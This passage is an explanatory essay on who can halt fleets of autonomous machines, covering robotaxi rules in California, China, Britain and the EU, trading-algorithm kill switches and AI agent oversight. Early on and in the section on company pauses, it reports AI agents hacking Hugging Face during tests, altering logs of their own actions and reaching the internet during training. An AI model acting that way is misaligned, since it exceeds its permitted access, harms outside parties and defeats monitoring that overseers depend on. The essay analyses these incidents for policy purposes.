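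The attack is weaker evidence of how the agents that customers use would behave. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI therefore needed to monitor its tests more closely than its products, but it monitored them less closely.

Monitors also depend on accurate logs. Forlini reports that some agents altered the logs of their own actions. An operator should therefore store logs where the agents can't change them, and check them against records from other systems.

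### What one company cannot see

Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in and OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, but neither company knew that these were the same event. Like the controls that Reid and colleagues describe, monitoring can't reach another organisation's agents.

A rise can also be too small for any one company to notice. Suppose five robotaxi companies each normally count 5 stops a minute, and a fault in a map they all use adds 2 to each count. With k = 5, each company's count of 7 is too low to build up a lasting total. The combined count rises from 25 to 35, and the same test applied to the combined count would raise an alarm in the fifth minute. The combined count varies more than each separate count, so it would need a higher threshold to keep false alarms as rare, but it could still reveal a fault that all five companies would miss.

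*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent's work may pass through models, tools and services from several suppliers, and that another company may control the logs needed to investigate an incident. The paper reports the conclusions of a three-day workshop of 30 experts, so it describes open problems more than it tests solutions.

Collecting more data can put users' privacy at risk, because tracing an error may require records of who used an agent and what they told it. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a medical agent, whose mistakes could be catastrophic and whose logs may contain intimate details about patients. They suggest keeping records in layers, giving each investigator access only to what they need, and deleting routine data sooner than evidence of an incident.

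Totals are easier to share than full records because a figure such as the number of cars stopped in a district each minute reveals little about any passenger. Companies could exchange these counts all the time and open the detailed records only after an alarm. But the counts would not identify the cause of the fault, and a company may not want rivals to know how often its machines fail.

Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigation to 7–13 July. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts from that period, including the agents' reasoning. This was unusually generous access, but the investigation did not cover the warnings of May and June or the week before OpenAI noticed the attack, so most of what the public knows about those periods comes from the company. OpenAI's technical report also leaves out the instructions the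 agents received.

There is no reliable public count of such incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the July attack the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified so far, but the company can't assess incidents its monitors missed. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI employees can flag incidents for possible disclosure and that an internal advisory group settles disagreements. Legal reporting duties could mean that companies no longer make some of these decisions themselves.

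Disclosure matters to other operators because they may have the same fault. In the weeks after the attack, according to Axios, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Baidu had still not published the cause of its Wuhan stoppage by September, so other robotaxi companies could not check their fleets for it.

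## Who can impose limits on a fleet, and what do the rules require?

Halting a fleet requires control over every machine in it, and that control weakens as more organisations take part. Reid and colleagues, writing about AI agents, distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. These settings also fit other fleets.

| Setting | Example | Who can halt the machines |
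|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one operator | One company's robotaxis | The operator, with one instruction |
| Federated governance: several operators under shared rules | Trading firms on one exchange | Each firm halts its own programs, and the exchange can halt trading for all |
| Open environment: no central authority | AI agents on the public internet | Each owner halts its own agents, and others can only refuse to deal with them |

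Suppose 300 robotaxis must leave a flooding district, and each owner has a 90% chance of getting all its cars out in time. If one company owns them all, the chance that all 300 get out in time is 90%. With three companies acting independently, it is 73%. With 300 separate owners, it is practically zero, although about 270 of the cars would still get out in time.

Shared rules make it possible again to halt everyone, but only where those rules apply. An exchange can halt its own market but not another exchange's. In an open environment, Reid and colleagues expect participants to distrust one another by default and to verify every interaction. A company can refuse to deal with an agent without proof of identity, but that agent can still deal with others. Someone must also be there to receive an order to halt. The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter a program, so Reid and colleagues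 want an identifiable party to answer for each agent.

In all of these settings, a company that supplies an AI model can stop the agents that run on it by withdrawing access. It can do this even if thousands of businesses run those agents and it owns none of them. The supplier cannot do this with an open-weight model, because users run their own copies.

On public roads, a government can impose shared rules on companies that never agreed to any. California has gone into more detail than most.

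### California's rules for robotaxi companies

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Several of the rules address problems that emergency crews faced during the San Francisco blackout.

According to the California DMV, companies that deploy light driverless vehicles have had to certify since 1 July 2026 that they staff an emergency telephone line whenever a car is on a public road. Staff must answer within 30 seconds and know the car's situation. Officials beside a car must be able to reach the staff just as quickly through a voice device. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

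Meeting a 30-second limit in a crisis takes many more people than the average workload suggests. Suppose 31 calls arrive at random over an hour and last five minutes on average. Three people could handle that work, but about 70% of callers would wait longer than 30 seconds. With six people, about 4% would wait that long.

The limit applies to calls from emergency officials but not to the cars' own requests for help. A backlog of those requests left cars standing at dark junctions in San Francisco.

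Companies must also report immobilised vehicles to the DMV every quarter. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* counts a vehicle as immobilised if it stops in an active traffic lane and someone then has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits 20 minutes for an answer and then drives on does not count. A report on the San Francisco blackout would therefore include about 63 immobilisations and omit the other 1,530 or so stoppages Waymo recorded. The reports will help the state find cars that break down, but they are a poor measure of how much a fleet obstructs a city.

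### Two minutes to give an order

Emergency officials can now send a company a geofencing message, which identifies an area that its vehicles must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet", but the rule sets no deadline for the vehicles to leave the area.

That gap could be long. If 60 robotaxis are inside the area, the company takes the full two minutes, and six cars a minute can get out through traffic, the last one leaves 12 minutes after the message. A car that is stuck behind another or has lost its connection may not leave at all.

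The DMV's earlier wording, shown in a marked-up text (California DMV, 2026), was stricter. It would have prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message let traffic resume. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that this went beyond AB 1777, the 2024 state law behind the rule. The DMV agreed and changed the definition to match the law.

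Even so, the DMV describes the stricter version in its announcement. It says that any car inside the area must leave and no more may enter, and it warns that violations could lead to restrictions or suspension. A company that gave the order within two minutes but left 20 cars in the area could fairly argue that it had met the rule's deadline. The DMV could still act against the company under its general powers if the cars posed an unreasonable risk.

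### What the state can restrict

Before these rules, the DMV's main sanctions were suspending or revoking a permit. It can now also reduce the number of cars a company runs each day in a chosen area, cut the company's operating hours, require a person in each car, or remove certain places, road types or weather from its operating domain. The announcement also lists restrictions on speed. The DMV could, for example, bar a company's taxis from freeways and let the rest of the service continue.

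For many violations, the DMV must give 30 days' written notice, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company can then ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

Robotaxis that block a fire engine might meet that definition, but those that only stop traffic might not. A jam can form and clear within an evening, so the DMV's power is more useful for preventing the next one. During a jam, the city depends on geofencing messages and the company's own decisions.

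The permit process also has a gap on fleet size. A company may state its expected fleet size in its safety case, the structured argument that its vehicles are safe enough, but the rules do not require it to. It must apply to amend its permit before making any of seven changes, including operating in a new area, on a new type of road, at different hours or with a new vehicle model, but adding cars of an approved model is not one of the seven. A company could therefore go from 100 cars to 1,000 without new DMV approval, even if a method that worked for 100 cars, such as asking staff to confirm each dark junction, fails for 1,000.

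The rules may not last in their present form. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, reports that the California Teamsters have vowed to sue and that state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules. It adds that some design requirements, such as the voice device, may conflict with federal authority over vehicle equipment.

### Why San Francisco could only ask questions

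California regulates driverless cars at the state level. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether they may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in them. The state's vehicle code bars cities from making their own rules on matters it covers unless it expressly allows them to.

San Francisco's supervisors could therefore call Waymo to a hearing but could not attach conditions to its service. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster. A regulator that controls a permit can treat a refusal to answer as a reason to restrict it, but the supervisors did not have that power.

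The California DMV's 2026 rules give cities more information and some power in emergencies. A company must notify local authorities in writing of the roads, days and hours on which its cars will run, but it does not need their consent. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The section that creates these notices does not attach a fine to them.

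A reasonable argument for state control is that the Bay Area has more than 100 cities, and a car that had to follow different software rules in each could hardly cross the region. But the state has the power to limit the cars, while cities have to deal with the traffic jams and know their own streets best. Britain has divided that power differently.

### China, Britain and the United Nations

A few weeks after Baidu's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, China suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide. The suspension blocked companies from adding cars, starting new tests or expanding to more cities (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The Straits Times reported in July that China had started issuing licences again.

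The freeze stopped every company's growth, including companies whose cars had not failed. This was blunt but had some logic, because the authorities had not disclosed the cause and rivals might have had the same weakness. The freeze did little about the cars already on the road, including any with a bad fallback. The draft national standard of June 2026 would address that weakness directly by requiring a car to cope by itself when it loses its connection.

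The United States could not have ordered a comparable freeze so easily. Gioino notes that the country has no federal law on autonomous vehicle safety, and that the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would create one, was still a draft in May. Bills in 2017 and 2021 failed. The federal road-safety regulator can act on defects through recalls, but states decide where driverless cars may operate.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how its vehicles drive. A vehicle that travels with nobody able to take over also needs a licensed operator. The government must approve individual models and monitor how automated vehicles perform in general. It can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

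The Act also gives local government a say that San Francisco lacks. A company that wants to run a taxi-like service needs a permit, and the national authority can grant one only if the local taxi-licensing authority consents. In London, the local authority is Transport for London. Permits can carry conditions, so a permit could limit the number of cars in an area. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody has yet tested these powers on a large fleet.

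The United Nations sets vehicle standards that many countries adopt. In January 2026, one of its working parties approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems. Under the draft, a manufacturer would need a safety case, an audited system for managing safety, and a way to monitor and report on its vehicles after sale. The draft uses type approval, in which a regulator checks a model before the manufacturer sells it. A regulator can use this check to establish that a car handles a dark junction well, but not to determine how many of those cars a district can hold, because that depends on the district.

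### Trading programs and AI agents

The European Union has regulated trading firms' algorithms much like a fleet since January 2018. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm that uses trading algorithms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it uses. The firm must test a new algorithm away from the live market and then introduce it with preset limits, for example on the number and value of its orders. Once a year it must check that its systems can handle twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

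In one of the required tests, the firm must check that its algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading in the market as a whole. It can only do this approximately, since it does not have its rivals' code and cannot reproduce how they would respond. The kill function is also limited, because it cancels orders that are still waiting but does not undo completed trades or sell unwanted shares. It would have stopped Knight Capital from buying more, but the firm would still have held the shares it had already bought.

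EU law therefore adds market-level controls. Exchanges must be able to halt or constrain trading when prices move sharply. They must also be able to cancel a member's orders if the member can't do so itself or if a regulator has suspended the member. These controls are a form of federated governance with legal force, and they work because every order has to pass through the exchange.

AI agents have no equivalent. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has no separate category for them, and the obligations that apply to them depend on their use and on the model they run on. The table compares the two sets of rules.

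| | Trading algorithms | High-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping one operator's systems | A kill function for all waiting orders | A person must be able to halt the system in a safe state |
| Tests before use | Must include the risk of disorderly trading | Cover the accuracy, robustness and security of the system |
| Stopping everyone's systems | The exchange can halt trading | No equivalent |
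| Applies from | January 2018 | December 2027 at the earliest |

An amending EU law delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). High-risk uses include hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. A fleet of agents that orders office supplies would probably not count as high-risk, even if it could spend large sums in an hour.

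The Act also requires companies that supply the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could stop many owners' agents at once. But a recall can't retrieve copies of an open-weight model, and for other models it would halt harmless agents along with dangerous ones.

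American states have mostly required disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires them to report within 72 hours. These laws will help regulators learn from failures like the attack on Hugging Face, but they do not limit what a fleet of agents may do.

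On 29 September 2026, US President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*. A company that breaks it may suffer some damage to its reputation, but no regulator can use the accord to stop its systems.

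### Companies that stopped themselves

The strictest limits on AI agents in 2026 came from the companies that built them. OpenAI (September 2026) reported in *Path to Astra* that after the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It paused again in September after a model in training reached the internet. Anthropic (August 2026) announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

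These were real limits, and no regulator could have imposed them as quickly. Each company controlled every agent involved, knew which systems were running and could stop them with an instruction. The pauses were also more convincing than a statement of principle because they slowed each company in a race it cares about.

However, a company that stops itself also decides when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume after the September incident once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and outsiders had no say in whether that confidence was justified. A company can also change a promise to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

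That exception follows the logic of an arms race, in which a company that stops alone falls behind and may let less careful rivals take the lead. But if every company keeps the exception, none will stop when the race is close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and one large company's refusal can easily give the rest a reason to continue.

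### The case for regulating the whole fleet

An operator weighs the costs it pays itself, but other people pay many of the costs of a fleet. In the earlier storm example, a flood costs 20 times as much as a pause, so the total loss is lowest if a robotaxi company pauses whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 5%. If three-quarters of the flood losses fall on other drivers, residents and the fire service, the company's own flood losses are five times the cost of pausing, so it will wait until the chance exceeds 20%.

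Making companies pay for harm afterwards would correct this without limiting fleets, provided somebody can trace the harm to a company and put a price on it. A crash usually meets both conditions. A jam that delays 10,000 people by 15 minutes wastes 2,500 hours in total, but no single person loses enough to sue.

Liability helps even less when several fleets cause the harm together. Suppose a district has kerb space for 200 cars, and three companies each plan to park 100 there in a blackout. Each plan would work on its own, but when a blackout happens, 300 cars arrive and 100 have nowhere to stop. No company made an error it could have found by examining its own fleet, because none could see the others' plans. A body that sees all three plans could find the conflict in advance and divide the space.

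This second argument is stronger because it holds even if every company is careful and pays for all the harm it causes. A body other than a government agency could fill this role, as an exchange does for traders, and robotaxi companies could set up a shared service for kerb space. But a company that gains by staying out can ignore a voluntary service, and on a public road it would still use the same kerb.

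Neither argument establishes what the limit should be. To cap the number of cars per district, a regulator needs a figure for each district, hour and type of weather, and the data for setting those figures come largely from the companies. If the cap is too low, it also protects whichever company already holds most of the permits.

### What a limit can cost

Halting a service can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Tony Han, the founder of the robotaxi company WeRide, has said that autonomous vehicles will probably never be completely safe but could be ten times safer than human drivers within a decade, as Gioino reports. He has a commercial interest in that forecast. Suppose it came true, and human drivers caused two injury crashes per million miles while robotaxis caused 0.2. If a fleet that drives 200,000 miles a day stopped, and its passengers travelled the same distance in human-driven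 cars, there would be about 0.36 extra injury crashes a day, or about 130 a year.

This objection therefore applies much more strongly to long freezes than to short halts. A pause of a few hours during a storm sacrifices almost no safety and may prevent a great deal of harm. If the cars really are safer, a nationwide freeze that lasts for months can do more harm than the failure that prompted it. Regulators can limit that harm by stating in advance what a company must fix or prove to resume. California's rules partly do this, since the DMV must lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has corrected the problem.

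Attackers could target any means of stopping every machine at once. California requires companies to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defence against false control commands, but a geofencing message arrives from outside, by any commonly available means of communication. A company has two minutes to act on it, which leaves little time to check whether it is genuine. A false message about a single junction would be a nuisance, but one that named the city centre could send every robotaxi fleet out of it at the same moment. Companies have 30 business days to set up the arrangement with each new official, which should be long enough to agree on a way to verify messages.

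For a command that halts a whole fleet, an operator can require more than one person's approval. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of stealing any one person's credentials, and each person is out of reach 5% of the time. If the events are independent, the choice looks like this:

| Approval needed | Chance that an attacker can halt the fleet | Chance that nobody can halt it when needed |
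|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 5% |
| Both of two people | 0.01% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three people | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Requiring two of three people to approve a limit on the fleet is better than relying on one person, because nobody can impose a limit alone and one person's absence doesn't block the decision. However, getting two approvals takes longer than getting one. The advantage also shrinks if all three people keep their credentials in the same system, since one break-in could expose them all.

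Uniform rules can also make separate fleets behave alike. Germany's solar panels had many owners and manufacturers, but they threatened the grid because a rule gave them all the same cut-off. Similarly, if a law required every robotaxi company to withdraw its cars at the same level of rainfall, cars from all the fleets would crowd the roads to the depots at once.

This argument is about how to write the rules more than whether to have them. Germany and Britain both used regulation to make machines act differently from one another. Germany fixed its problem with another rule, which assigned 16 different cut-offs, and Britain requires car chargers to wait for random times. California's emergency zones do not yet have such a requirement. Each company chooses its own way out, so several fleets may pick the same street. An official who wants to keep that street clear for ambulances has to include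 it in the area to avoid.
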